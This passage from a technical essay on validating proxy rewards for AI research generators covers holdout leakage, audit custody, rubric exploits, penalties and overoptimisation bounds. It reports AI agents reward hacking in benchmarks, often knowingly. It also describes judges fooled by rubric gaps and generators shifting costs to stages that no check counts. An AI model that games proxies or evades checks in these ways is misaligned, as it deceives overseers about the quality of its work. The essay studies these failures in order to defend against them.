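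These holdouts contained thousands of examples, and a research audit might contain 50. If two versions of a proxy disagree on half the ideas, Sun and colleagues' rule requires the new one to be about 5 percentage points better to pass the first test with 2,000 examples, or about 32 points better with 50. The threshold rises with each later test. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) adds noise to the answers instead, but the results of a 50-example audit are already very noisy. A small holdout can probably support only a few decisions before the designer has to replace it.

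### Time-split holdouts and leaked knowledge

Designers who can't wait for new outcomes can hold out past ones by date. They train the proxy on outcomes from before a cutoff and test it on later ones, much as *HINDSIGHT* did with papers. This time split is closer to real use than a random split, because in use a proxy has to predict results that don't exist yet. The main risk is leakage, since the later results may already be in a language model's training data.

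The usual check for leakage is to compare a model's accuracy on events before and after its training data ends. If it does much better on the earlier events, people suspect leakage. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, showed that this check doesn't work. They tested five leading models only on questions whose answers appeared after their training data ended, so none could have memorised an answer. Four of the five still did better on the older questions, probably because their knowledge was less out of date for those. Equal accuracy before and after the training data ends doesn't rule out leakage either.

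Even a little leakage can make a proxy look much better than it is. Suppose a forecast made without leaked information gives a method a 60% chance of working, and the method works. The squared error is $(1 - 0.6)^2 = 0.16$. If leaked information moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 80%, the error falls to 0.04, which is three quarters of the improvement that knowing the outcome would give.

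Several obvious precautions fail:

- Telling the model to ignore what it knows isn't enough. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) notes that a model can avoid mentioning later facts while its forecasts still benefit from them.
- The official end date of the training data is unreliable. *OracleProto* (2026) cites evidence that the effective date varies by topic.
- Searches limited to older documents can still return newer material when the dates attached to web pages are wrong, as *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) points out.

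Zhang and Stadie recommend two better checks. The first is to look for a sudden drop in accuracy exactly where the training data ends, which is a sign of leakage because accuracy should otherwise decline gradually. The second is to compare the model with an older one that can't have seen any of the results. If both lose accuracy on later questions at the same rate, leakage probably isn't the cause. Both checks depend on assumptions. For example, if the older model is too weak to benefit from recent knowledge, the newer one will look contaminated.

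The cleanest holdout is a set of results that don't exist yet. A designer can freeze the generator and the proxy, record the scores, and only then have people carry out the ideas. That rules out leakage but means waiting for the results.

### Who should hold the audit data

The designer of a reward shouldn't hold the data used to test it. Anyone who can see the audit results will be tempted to adjust the reward until it matches them, perhaps without noticing. A separate group should draw the sample, record each idea's audit probability, store the results, and report only whether a new reward passes. The group should also hide the proxy scores from the people who carry out and judge the ideas, because a researcher may work harder on an idea with a high score.

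The generator should not have direct access to the data either. Bertran and colleagues stored their validation data outside the agents' workspace and let them query it only through a separate program. In *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026), an agent searched for better economic forecasts, and the researchers assembled the test data, covering 2017 to 2025, only after the search had finished. They warn that an agent with internet access could download such data itself, and suggest restricting its internet access and the files it can read. These restrictions would keep the agent from looking up the answers, but a language model's training data may still include information about the economy in those years.

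The group needs to keep the outcomes of an audit secret only until a new audit replaces it. It can then release them for training, since final outcomes are too expensive to use only as tests.

### Delays, small budgets and ideas nobody will carry out

If a final outcome takes two years to arrive, the designer has probably retrained the generator many times since it produced the idea. The outcome still helps validate the proxy for that class of ideas, but it doesn't show whether the current generator has found a new way to exploit the proxy. Targeted audits with a quicker outcome, such as the result of a medium-sized experiment, can help, though that outcome is also a proxy.

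Small audits also make it hard to compare proxies. In a drug-screening competition described in *CACHE Challenge #1*, a team tested 24 compounds chosen with one method and found no hits, while another method had a hit rate of about 3.4%. A method with that hit rate would still find nothing in 24 tests about 45% of the time, so the team couldn't tell which was better. Research ideas may succeed more often than that, but auditing even 24 would cost about $65,000.

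Some ideas will never be audited because carrying them out is too expensive, too dangerous or too dull. The corrected estimate can't account for these ideas because it divides by the audit probability, which is zero for them. Replacing them with more attractive ideas brings back verification bias, since the audit again covers only what people find promising. It is more honest to report a range. If nobody will carry out 10% of the ideas and 15% of the others succeed, the overall success rate is between 13.5% and 23.5%. Auditing more of the other ideas can't narrow that range. The designer could pay people more to take on the unpopular ideas, or exclude those ideas from the reward and accept that the proxy remains untested on them.

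## How can a reward catch effects that bypass the proxy?

An audit finds harm only after someone has carried out the idea that causes it. A reward can sometimes catch the problem earlier if it includes measurements besides the proxy. The history of the drug torcetrapib shows why this is worth trying but hard to do well.

### Torcetrapib

Torcetrapib blocks CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol between particles in the blood. Blocking it raises HDL cholesterol and lowers LDL cholesterol, and people with high HDL and low LDL tend to have less heart disease. Pfizer tested the drug in a trial called ILLUMINATE. It gave 7,533 high-risk patients torcetrapib plus a statin, and 7,534 the statin plus a placebo. The American College of Cardiology's *Investigation of Lipid Level Management to Understand its Impact in Atherosclerotic Events* (2010) gives these results:

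| | Torcetrapib and statin | Statin alone |
|---|---|---|
| Change in HDL after 12 months | +34.2 mg/dl | +0.5 mg/dl |
| Change in LDL after 12 months | −21.5 mg/dl | +0.9 mg/dl |
| Change in systolic blood pressure | +5.4 mm Hg | +0.9 mm Hg |
| Major cardiovascular events (hazard ratio 1.25) | 6.2% | 5.0% |
| Deaths (hazard ratio 1.58) | 1.2% | 0.8% |

Torcetrapib raised HDL by 72%. But patients taking it died at 1.58 times the rate of the others, and Pfizer stopped the trial after a median follow-up of 550 days instead of the planned 4.5 years.

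The drug really did improve cholesterol, so a more precise cholesterol test would not have revealed the harm. Blood pressure was a better clue. *Improving Assessment of Drug Safety Through Proteomics* (Williams, Murthy and colleagues, 2018) reports that the drug's developers knew early on that it raised blood pressure.

Adding blood pressure to the assessment would still have wrongly predicted a benefit from torcetrapib. Williams and colleagues calculated patients' Framingham scores, a standard estimate of cardiovascular risk based on cholesterol, blood pressure and other factors. After three months on the drug, the estimated risk had fallen from 6.1% to 4.6% because the better cholesterol outweighed the higher blood pressure. The score's penalty for blood pressure would have had to be about 1.5 percentage points larger just to cancel the predicted benefit.

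The rise in blood pressure may not have caused the deaths. Patients whose systolic pressure rose by more than 2.5 mm Hg died less often than the rest (0.9% versus 1.5%). The rise was perhaps a sign of wider disruption, since torcetrapib changed the levels of 200 of the 986 blood proteins that Williams and colleagues analysed. A risk score based on nine proteins rose by 1.08 percentage points at three months, compared with the statin group. The score would have been a useful warning, but Williams and colleagues calculated it years after the trial, and the company that makes the protein test funded their analysis.

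Side effects may explain only part of the failure. *High-Density Lipoprotein* points out that dalcetrapib, another CETP blocker, did not raise blood pressure but still did not reduce cardiovascular deaths. Raising HDL may do less good than people expected.

### False gains and hidden costs

Research generators can have two kinds of off-pathway effects. In a false gain, the proxy rises although the idea is no better. A hidden harm is a real drawback that the proxy doesn't measure, like torcetrapib's effect on blood pressure.

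| Off-pathway effect | Example | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| False gain | Fashionable wording impresses a judge | Reword the idea and score it again |
| False gain | Test data leak into training | Test on new data from new sources |
| False gain | The code computes the metric wrongly | Run it on data that contain no signal |
| False gain | The result depends on a lucky random seed | Repeat the experiment with other seeds |
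| Hidden cost | The method needs too much computing power | Set a budget |
| Hidden cost | Most ideas concern the same topic | Compare ideas across the whole batch |
| Hidden cost | The experiment is dangerous | Have experts check it before anyone runs it |

Some of these checks are already common in automated peer review, where they raise the same problem. Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, argues that automated evaluation of science is a reward design problem, because researchers will shift their effort toward whatever the evaluator measures. She adds that replication won't necessarily expose a false gain. If test data leak into training, a method can beat its baseline every time someone repeats the experiment.

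Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, measured how often AI agents exploit leaks of this kind. They gave seven agents prediction tasks with a shortcut that raised the score on a public test set but not on a hidden one. In one task, many rows of data came from the same source, such as one user or device. For a row with features $x$ from source $e$, the agent had to predict

$$y = \beta^{\top} x + b_e + \text{noise}.$$

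An agent can estimate $\beta$ from the training data and use it on any source. The offset $b_e$ is unrelated to the features, so an agent can learn it only from other rows with the same source. The public test set reused the training sources, so agents could estimate each source's offset by averaging its earlier values. The hidden set contained only new sources, so this method didn't help there.

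Two model judges classified 57.1% of all runs as reward hacking, and 82.5% of runs on this task. That label is a little harsh for half the runs, in which the instructions asked for a high public score and didn't mention leakage. But a warning against leakage lowered the rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%. For six of the seven agents, at least 88% of the hacked runs contained signs that the agent had recognised the problem. Telling a generator to avoid false gains is not enough, at least with these models. A reward based on the hidden score would be much safer, though the designer would have to replace the hidden data from time to time, as with any reused holdout.

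### How generators exploit rubrics

A written idea can't be scored on a hidden test set, so designers often use a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. A model judge decides whether the text meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that it meets. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found two ways in which this reward fails, although it looks harder to game than a single overall score. They trained models to answer medical and scientific questions, not to propose research, but the rewards worked in the same way.

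The judge sometimes credited criteria that an answer had not met. Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues measured the share of criteria the judge had just begun to credit that three stronger models all rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The most common mistake was to accept an answer that met only part of a criterion, such as one that named a treatment without giving the reason for it. With a stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

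The other failure was in the rubric, and using stronger judges didn't fix it. When the three stronger models used the rubric, they picked the trained medical model's answers over the original model's on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, the same three models picked the original's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much longer.

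A likely reason is that about 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% went to criteria about correctness or what to leave out. It is easier to list what a good answer should contain than all the ways it could mislead. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test whether a different balance would have prevented the decline, so this explanation remains a hypothesis. A rubric for research ideas could easily have the same imbalance, with points for including a baseline, an ablation and a discussion of risks, but no penalty for an experiment that can't answer the question.

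*RubricArmor* *(2026)* tries to repair such defects before training starts.

### Weighted penalties

The obvious remedy is to subtract points for each off-pathway effect that the designer can measure:

$$R(x) = r(x) - \sum_j w_j\, c_j(x).$$

Here $r(x)$ is the idea's proxy score, $c_j(x)$ is the size of effect $j$, and the weight $w_j$ is the number of points that one unit of the effect costs. In a rubric, criteria with negative weights do the same job. The formula that Mahmoud and colleagues give is

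$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|},$$

where $g_k$ is 1 if criterion $k$ holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for a clear mechanism, 3 for a fair baseline, and −2 for an invented result. An idea with a clear mechanism, no baseline and an invented result scores $5/10 = 0.5$. Without the invented result, it scores $(5+2)/10 = 0.7$. The formula allows for such penalties, but every weight in the data that Mahmoud and colleagues used was positive.

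A penalty works only as well as the check behind it, and hard training magnifies whatever the check misses. In the first section's example, ideas with a flaw that earned one extra point rose from 0.1% to 96% of the output at $\lambda = 0.1$. Suppose a new check recognises 60% of the kinds of flawed idea and penalises them so heavily that they disappear. The other 40% still grow to 90% of the output. If the check recognises 99% of the kinds, flawed ideas still make up 18% of the output.

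Unpredictable checks avoid this problem because any kind of flawed idea might be checked. If the designer thoroughly examines a random 10% of ideas and takes off 20 points for a flaw, a flawed idea loses two points on average and gains only one. Checking only a sample also makes it practical to use more demanding checks. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) applies a related idea to rubrics by leaving out a random subset of the criteria at each training step, so the rubric keeps changing.

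But with the usual rescaling by each group's standard deviation, no score in a group of four ideas can fall below −1.73, however large the penalty. If one idea is flawed and the other three are equally good, the flawed one gets +1.73 when the check misses it and −1.73 when the check catches it. Checking 10% of ideas would therefore still reward the flaw on average, and the designer would have to check more than half to discourage it. Skipping the rescaling would remove this limit but make training noisier.

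### Limits instead of penalties

It can be hard to say how many points an hour of computing is worth, but a laboratory usually knows how many hours it can afford. It can then set a limit and let the training procedure find the weight. *LACONIC* *(2026)* does this for the length of a model's answers. With the cost $L$ of an idea in place of length, the generator should maximise its average reward while keeping its average cost within a budget $B$. In practice, each idea's reward becomes

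$$r - m\left(\frac{L}{B} - 1\right),$$

where the multiplier $m$ starts at zero and changes after each round of training:

$$m \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; m + \eta\left(\frac{\bar{L}}{B} - 1\right)\right).$$

$\bar{L}$ is the average cost in that round and $\eta$ sets the size of the change. Suppose the budget is 100 hours per idea, the generator's ideas need 150 on average, and $\eta$ is 0.1. The multiplier grows by 0.05 per round. If the average is still 150 after ten rounds, the multiplier is 0.5, so an idea that needs 200 hours loses half a point and one that needs 50 gains a quarter. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* *(2025)* reports a training run in which the multiplier rose while the model exceeded its limit on harmful content and fell once the model was within it. A designer with several limits can give each one its own multiplier, as *Provable Last-Iterate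 Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* *(2026)* describes.

A limit on the average is suitable for compute, because a few good ideas may deserve far more of it than the rest. It is a bad way to handle danger, because many harmless proposals could offset a hazardous one. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* *(2025)* replaces the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only to violations. This penalty is applied to each idea separately, but a high enough proxy score could still outweigh it. For serious hazards, blocking the idea regardless of its score is safer.

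Crowding needs different treatment because no single idea causes it. If 60 of 100 ideas use the same mechanism, each may look fine on its own. The designer can give each idea a penalty that grows with the share of the batch using the same mechanism. An independent check should identify each idea's mechanism, or the generator could escape the penalty by renaming the mechanism.

### Negative controls

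A negative control is a test in which the real effect can't occur, so any apparent effect must have another cause. Prasad and colleagues included one in their benchmark, with random noise as the features and coin flips as the labels. No legitimate method could be right more than 50% of the time on new data, so an agent that reported a higher score had fitted the labels in the public test set.

A search can produce larger gains by chance when the test set is small. The smallest version had only 20 public test rows, so the accuracy of one set of random guesses has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. An agent that tries 50 unrelated sets of guesses and keeps the best will score about 75%. With 20,000 test rows, the same search would reach only about 51%. A designer should therefore run the generator's whole search, not just its final method, on the data without signal to measure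 the gain it can produce by chance. Only a gain well above that level should earn a reward.

Agents hacked the negative-control task in 16.3% of runs, far less often than the tasks with a real signal. A generator that doesn't hack a negative control may therefore still take a shortcut on other tasks.

Designers should also test the judge with negative controls, such as an idea whose mechanism comes from an unrelated proposal, or an answer with no content, like the placeholders that fooled the judge Salimi and colleagues built. If the score hardly drops, the judge is rewarding something other than the idea.

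A designer whose monitor finds no reward hacking should also check that it can detect a bias planted on purpose before trusting that result. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They gave a judge known biases, so they could see when a model began to exploit one and whether a monitoring agent noticed.

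### Rewording the idea

According to Hullman, one experiment with conference papers found that authors could game AI reviewers by having an AI rewrite the paper. A designer can use rewriting for the opposite purpose, to measure how much of a score comes from the wording. Suppose a judge scores two ideas in two styles:

| | Plain wording | Fashionable wording |
|---|---|---|
| Idea A | 6 | 8 |
| Idea B | 7 | 9 |

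Idea B scores one point higher than idea A when both are written in the same style, but fashionable wording adds two points to either idea. If the generator writes A in fashionable wording and B in plain wording, A wins by 8 to 7. To remove this advantage, the designer can have a separate model restate every idea in the same plain format before the judge sees it. Averaging the scores of several restatements would also reduce the noise.

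The danger is that the rewriter improves a vague proposal by adding a sensible mechanism that the original didn't contain, much as Salimi and colleagues' judge filled in missing answers. The rewriter should mark missing details as missing, and people should compare a sample of originals with their restatements. Rewording also can't correct for fashionable topics, since the topic is part of the content.

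### Removing the claimed mechanism

Torcetrapib is also an example of how to test a mechanism. Rats don't have CETP, the protein the drug blocks. When researchers gave rats torcetrapib, their blood pressure rose anyway, as *High-Density Lipoprotein* reports, so the rise couldn't have come from blocking CETP.

Machine-learning researchers call the equivalent test an ablation. Suppose a generator proposes a memory module for a language model. The designer runs three versions:

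1. The standard model scores 70%.
2. The model with the memory module scores 76%.
3. The model with ordinary layers of the same size in place of the module scores 75%.

The total gain is six points, but only one depends on the mechanism. The other five probably come from the larger model or from more careful tuning. A reward based on the one-point difference would not credit the generator for model size. The third version is important because deleting the module would also make the model smaller, which would exaggerate the module's benefit.

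This test can also mislead. If two parts of an idea do the same job, removing either one changes nothing, even though the idea would fail if both were removed. The designer then has to remove them together. The test needs at least one more experiment per idea, so it makes sense to save it for ideas with large gains and a random sample of the rest.

### Effects that nobody thought to measure

All these checks depend on someone guessing what might go wrong. Williams and colleagues call the choice of warning signs a "guessing game" and recommend measuring as many proteins as possible instead. A research laboratory could similarly record everything that is easy to measure about an experiment, such as memory use, running time, errors on each subgroup and file changes.

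Broad measurement produces false alarms. With 986 measurements and a 5% error rate for each, a harmless drug would trigger about 49. Statistical corrections reduce that number, but the designer still has to work out which changes matter. In *Forecasting off-target drug toxicity using proteomic and genetic data*, Brody, Sitlani and colleagues (2025) used natural genetic differences between people to estimate the effects of changing a protein's level. Of 95 proteins that torcetrapib had altered, apparently not through its effect on cholesterol, 17 seemed to affect at least one health outcome. Fewer than half of these matched the harms in the trial. Brody and colleagues also note that analyses of only the drug's intended target, CETP, had reproduced none of the harms. So a designer who tests only the mechanism in a generator's proposal will probably miss most side effects too.

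A penalty can also become a proxy. If the designer penalises the computing time of the final experiment, the generator can move the work into an earlier tuning stage that nobody counts. Hullman doubts that anyone can build an evaluator that researchers can't game, because scientific quality doesn't reduce to a fixed set of signals. Instead, she suggests stating what each signal is supposed to indicate, when it would mislead, and how people are likely to adapt to it.

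Finally, penalties can reject good ideas. Anacetrapib, a later CETP blocker, also raised blood pressure slightly, but it reduced cardiovascular events in a large trial, according to *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein (CETP) as a drug target for cardiovascular disease*. A rule that rejected every CETP blocker that raised blood pressure would have stopped both torcetrapib and anacetrapib. The mechanism test can also reject good ideas. Gamma-interferon prevented serious infections without any measurable effect on bacterial killing, the mechanism researchers had expected. The failed test would have shown that this explanation was wrong, even though the drug worked. In the Institute of Medicine's summary, Fleming speculates that the drug may have helped antibiotics enter cells.

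In Hullman's example, a reviewer who demanded consistent gains across many test conditions might have discouraged early work on large language models, because the models' gains were uneven.

### Sending an idea to review

A designer can reduce this harm by having a warning trigger a review instead of automatically lowering the idea's score. Suppose 50 of 1,000 ideas have a serious hidden flaw, and a check catches 80% of them but also flags 10% of the sound ideas. It flags 40 flawed ideas and 95 sound ones, so an automatic penalty would affect more than twice as many sound ideas as flawed ones. With a review, people would need to examine only the 135 flagged ideas instead of all 1,000.

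Hullman distinguishes integrity checks, such as whether the citations exist and the code produces the reported numbers, from contestable signs of quality, such as whether a result holds under many different analyses. An idea that fails an integrity check can lose its reward automatically, without a reviewer. The contestable signs are better used to choose which ideas a reviewer should examine more closely.

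During training, the designer can leave a flagged idea out of its group's comparison until the review is finished, so the generator learns nothing from it in the meantime. This removes the incentive to produce flagged ideas without penalizing those that turn out to be sound. But it slows training, and a generator that produces many flagged ideas could overwhelm the reviewers.

Hullman warns that human review is not enough by itself, because people tend to rely too much on an AI system's warnings, especially when they have little time. The designer could mix unflagged ideas into the reviewers' queue and ask them to judge each idea before revealing whether the check had flagged it. That would also show how many flaws the check misses.

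Reviewers also need the power to order a test that measures the outcome itself. If a committee had used the Framingham score to review torcetrapib's effect on blood pressure, it would probably have approved the drug. The safety board that ended the trial had counts of heart attacks, strokes and deaths.

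## How hard can a proxy be optimised before it misleads?

A penalty or a review catches only the faults someone thought to look for. Designers can limit the damage from other faults by optimising the proxy less, because a fault that is rare in a generator's ordinary output becomes common only when training or selection favours it.

Medicine is less of a guide here than for the other safeguards, because the drugs that statisticians use to validate a surrogate didn't come from thousands of rounds of training against it. A proxy for research ideas can pass an audit of the generator's early ideas and still fail after much more training against the proxy.

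### Picking the best of many ideas

The simplest way to optimise a proxy is best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the generator writes $n$ ideas and the designer carries out the one with the highest proxy score. Suppose that the proxy scores and true values of ordinary ideas both follow a standard normal distribution, with a correlation of 0.5. Suppose also that one idea in 1,000 is an exploit, which always scores higher on the proxy than ordinary ideas but has a true value of −3.

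If there is no exploit among the $n$ ideas, the winner's expected true value is half its expected proxy score $m_n$, which is 1.54 for ten ideas and 3.24 for 1,000. The chance of having no exploit is $0.999^n$, so the expected true value is

$$0.999^n \cdot \frac{m_n}{2} - 3\,(1 - 0.999^n).$$

| Ideas compared | KL divergence | Chance that the winner is an exploit | Expected true value | Expected true value if there were no exploits |
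|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1% | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| 50 | 2.9 | 5% | 0.92 | 1.12 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 10% | 0.85 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 63% | −1.30 | 1.62 |

The best results come from comparing about 50 ideas. When about 400 are compared, the winner is no better on average than an idea picked at random.

A small random audit could easily miss such rare exploits, which is the problem that Dandapanthula and colleagues designed envelope sampling to solve.

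### What the KL divergence measures

The KL divergences in the table come from the formula

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The formula follows from how sampling changes each idea's probability. Let $u$ be the share of possible ideas with a lower proxy score than a given idea. For a random idea, $u$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Best-of-$n$ sampling multiplies an idea's probability by $n u^{n-1}$. With $n = 10$, the top idea becomes ten times as likely and the median idea about a fiftieth as likely. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor among the selected ideas, or $\log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u]$. The average of $\log u$ among them is $-1/n$, so the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$.

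*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is only an upper bound. If a model has two equally likely outputs, the KL divergence can't exceed $\log 2$, or about 0.69, however large $n$ is. The formula is nearly exact when the model rarely writes the same text twice, which is normal for a research idea of a few hundred words.

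KL divergence measures how much selection has changed the output, but not whether the change was good. In the example, going from 100 ideas to 1,000 adds only 2.3 to the KL divergence but turns a clear gain into a large loss. The KL divergence would be the same if there were no exploits.

Win rates can mislead in the same way if they are measured with the same reward that selected the output. Beirami and colleagues measure them this way. They show that the best of $n$ outputs beats a random one at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time, and conclude that very good tradeoffs between win rate and KL divergence are possible with $n$ below 1,000. In the example, the best of 1,000 ideas beats a random idea on the proxy 99.9% of the time, although its expected true value is much lower.

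### Why the tail of the error matters

Whether hard selection fails depends on how often the proxy's errors are very large. Suppose the proxy score is the true value plus an independent error. The true value is normal with a variance of 1, and the error has a variance of 3, so the correlation between the score and the true value is again 0.5. The table compares a normal error with an error from Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has the same variance but produces extreme values much more often.

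| Proxy score | Expected true value with normal error | Expected true value with heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.25 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 5.00 | 0.20 |

A normal error almost never reaches 10, so an idea that scores 10 probably has both a high true value and a lucky error. The heavy-tailed error exceeds 10 about once in a thousand ideas, so it can produce that score by itself, and the idea is probably ordinary. A designer who knew only the variance or the correlation couldn't tell which case applied.

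Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty may not help when errors are heavy-tailed. A model can then earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence and no improvement in true value.

Suppose the chance of a reward above $t$ is $t^{-3}$. Rewards above 1,000 then occur once in a billion outputs. If training makes them occur once in a thousand, they add at least one point to the average reward. The KL divergence is only about 0.013, much less than the 0.19 from picking the better of two outputs. If the errors were rarer and larger, the divergence would be even smaller. But if the chance of a reward above $t$ were $e^{-t}$, adding a point in this way would require a KL divergence of about 1.

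A bounded reward, such as Kale and colleagues' 0 to 5 score or Tong and colleagues' 0 to 1 score, rules out this particular failure. But a bound is a drawback if a few ideas account for most of the value. Kale and colleagues' highest class starts at about 40 citations a year, so their generator gets no extra reward for an idea that would earn 4,000.

Bounded rewards can still fail in other ways, as the exploits in the first example show. Light-tailed errors are safe in Kwa and colleagues' theorems only if they are independent of the true value. Suppose a judge scores very good and very bad ideas exactly but makes errors with a standard deviation of 2 on ideas within one standard deviation of the average. The judge is unbiased at every level of true value, but a score of 8 is more likely to come from a badly overrated ordinary idea than from an idea whose true value is 8. At high enough scores,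 nearly every winner is ordinary. Research judges might have this problem if mediocre proposals are harder to evaluate than obviously good or bad ones.

Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models for chatbots. The rewards for ordinary text looked light-tailed. They then searched for text with an unusually high reward from one of the models. Making 1% of a chatbot's outputs the highest-reward text they found would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. This result is reassuring, but a stronger search might find worse errors, and nobody has published a similar test for judges of research ideas.

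### Scaling laws for overoptimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true reward rises and then falls as a language model is optimised harder against a proxy. Human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for the true reward. This model labelled 100,000 comparisons between pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models on most of these labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the true reward.

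With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the gain in true reward followed

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

for best-of-$n$ sampling and

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

for reinforcement learning. The constant $\alpha$ describes the initial gain, and $\beta$ describes how quickly optimisation erodes it. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

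For best-of-$n$, the gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and disappears at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the gain disappears at $e$ times the peak distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. So a designer who notices the true reward falling after the peak has some room to stop before the whole gain is lost.

They think $\beta$ mostly reflects answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers may be better only up to a point, but a proxy can learn that longer is always better. Larger proxy models had a smaller $\beta$. When trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, even large proxies did little better than chance.

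Two of their results matter for setting limits:

- Reinforcement learning used much more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ to get the same improvement. A KL budget that is safe for one method may therefore be wrong for the other.
- Adding a KL penalty did not increase the true reward at a given KL divergence. It just made training stop moving sooner, much like early stopping. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

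*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found overoptimisation in methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, and found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods. Correcting for the length of answers didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse.

Gao and colleagues didn't find a clear rule for how the results depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. In their model, the true rewards of different outputs are independent and normal with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the proxy learns from $M$ comparisons, $p$ is the share of outputs that are relevant to any one prompt, and $K$ is the KL budget, then the expected gain is at most

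$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Once the KL budget $K$ exceeds the logarithm of the amount of data, increasing it can't bring further gain, but can still let the generator exploit the proxy. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend a budget that grows with that logarithm.

They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ and $\log M$ fitted the highest true reward almost equally well ($R^2 = 0.992$ and $0.990$), while $M$ itself fitted much worse ($0.571$). Both of the better fits imply that the highest true reward rises slowly with more data. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%.

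The same argument gives a rough limit for research ideas, where data are much scarcer. The proof depends on the number of different outputs in the comparisons, which is at most $2M$. If the designer has carried out 35 ideas and all of them are relevant to a new problem, the useful KL budget is at most $\log 36$, or about 3.6, which is equivalent to picking the best of about 100 ideas. If only a tenth of the 35 are relevant, the limit falls to 1.5, or the best of about 11. A real judge also has knowledge from its earlier training, so these numbers are at best a starting point.

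All of these experiments used another model or a model's verdicts as a stand-in for the true reward. If the stand-in and the proxy share a mistake, the experiment can't reveal it, so the curves may overstate how hard a proxy for the quality of research ideas can be optimised before it misleads.

### Penalising rare outputs more heavily

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) suggest replacing the KL penalty. They first define a proxy as reasonable if it correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of some original policy, such as an untrained generator or ordinary human drivers. They then define reward hacking as optimising such a proxy in a way that makes the true reward lower than it was under the original policy.

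In one simulation, self-driving cars shared a motorway with human drivers and were trained to maximise average speed, as a proxy for short journeys. Higher speed goes with shorter journeys in normal driving, but the trained cars blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moved quickly while everyone on the ramps waited.

If the correlation is $r$, they prove that the gain in true reward, in standard deviations, is at least

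$$\frac{1}{r}\left(G - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right),$$

where $G$ is the gain in proxy reward in standard deviations. $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence, another measure of how far the new policy has moved from the original one. It averages the ratio between the new and old probabilities and subtracts 1, whereas the KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio.

Suppose training raises an exploit's share of outputs from 0.1% to 10%. This adds $0.1 \times \log 100 = 0.46$ to the KL divergence and $0.1 \times 100 = 10$ to the chi-squared divergence. A bound in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) implies that, for best-of-$n$, the chi-squared divergence is at most $(n-1)^2/(2n-1)$. This limit grows roughly in proportion to $n$, from about 4 for ten ideas to about 500 for 1,000, while the KL divergence rises only from 1.4 to 5.9.

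The guarantee is very cautious. With normally distributed proxy scores and a correlation of 0.5, it ensures a gain only when the designer picks from five ideas or fewer. The largest guaranteed gain is 0.14, from picking the best of three, whereas the ordinary ideas in the first example would gain 0.42. The penalty is also the same for good and bad rare ideas. If training makes a brilliant one-in-a-million idea appear 1% of the time, the KL divergence rises by about 0.09 but the chi-squared divergence rises by 100, so the penalty could discourage a research generator from producing such ideas.

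Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalties in five environments. The usual KL penalty measures how differently the new and original policies act in the same situation. They also tried penalising changes in how often the policy ends up in each situation. The distinction matters when small changes in action add up, as when a system that controls a diabetic patient's insulin gives slightly too little each time. Higher numbers are better, and units differ between rows.

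| Environment | Original policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
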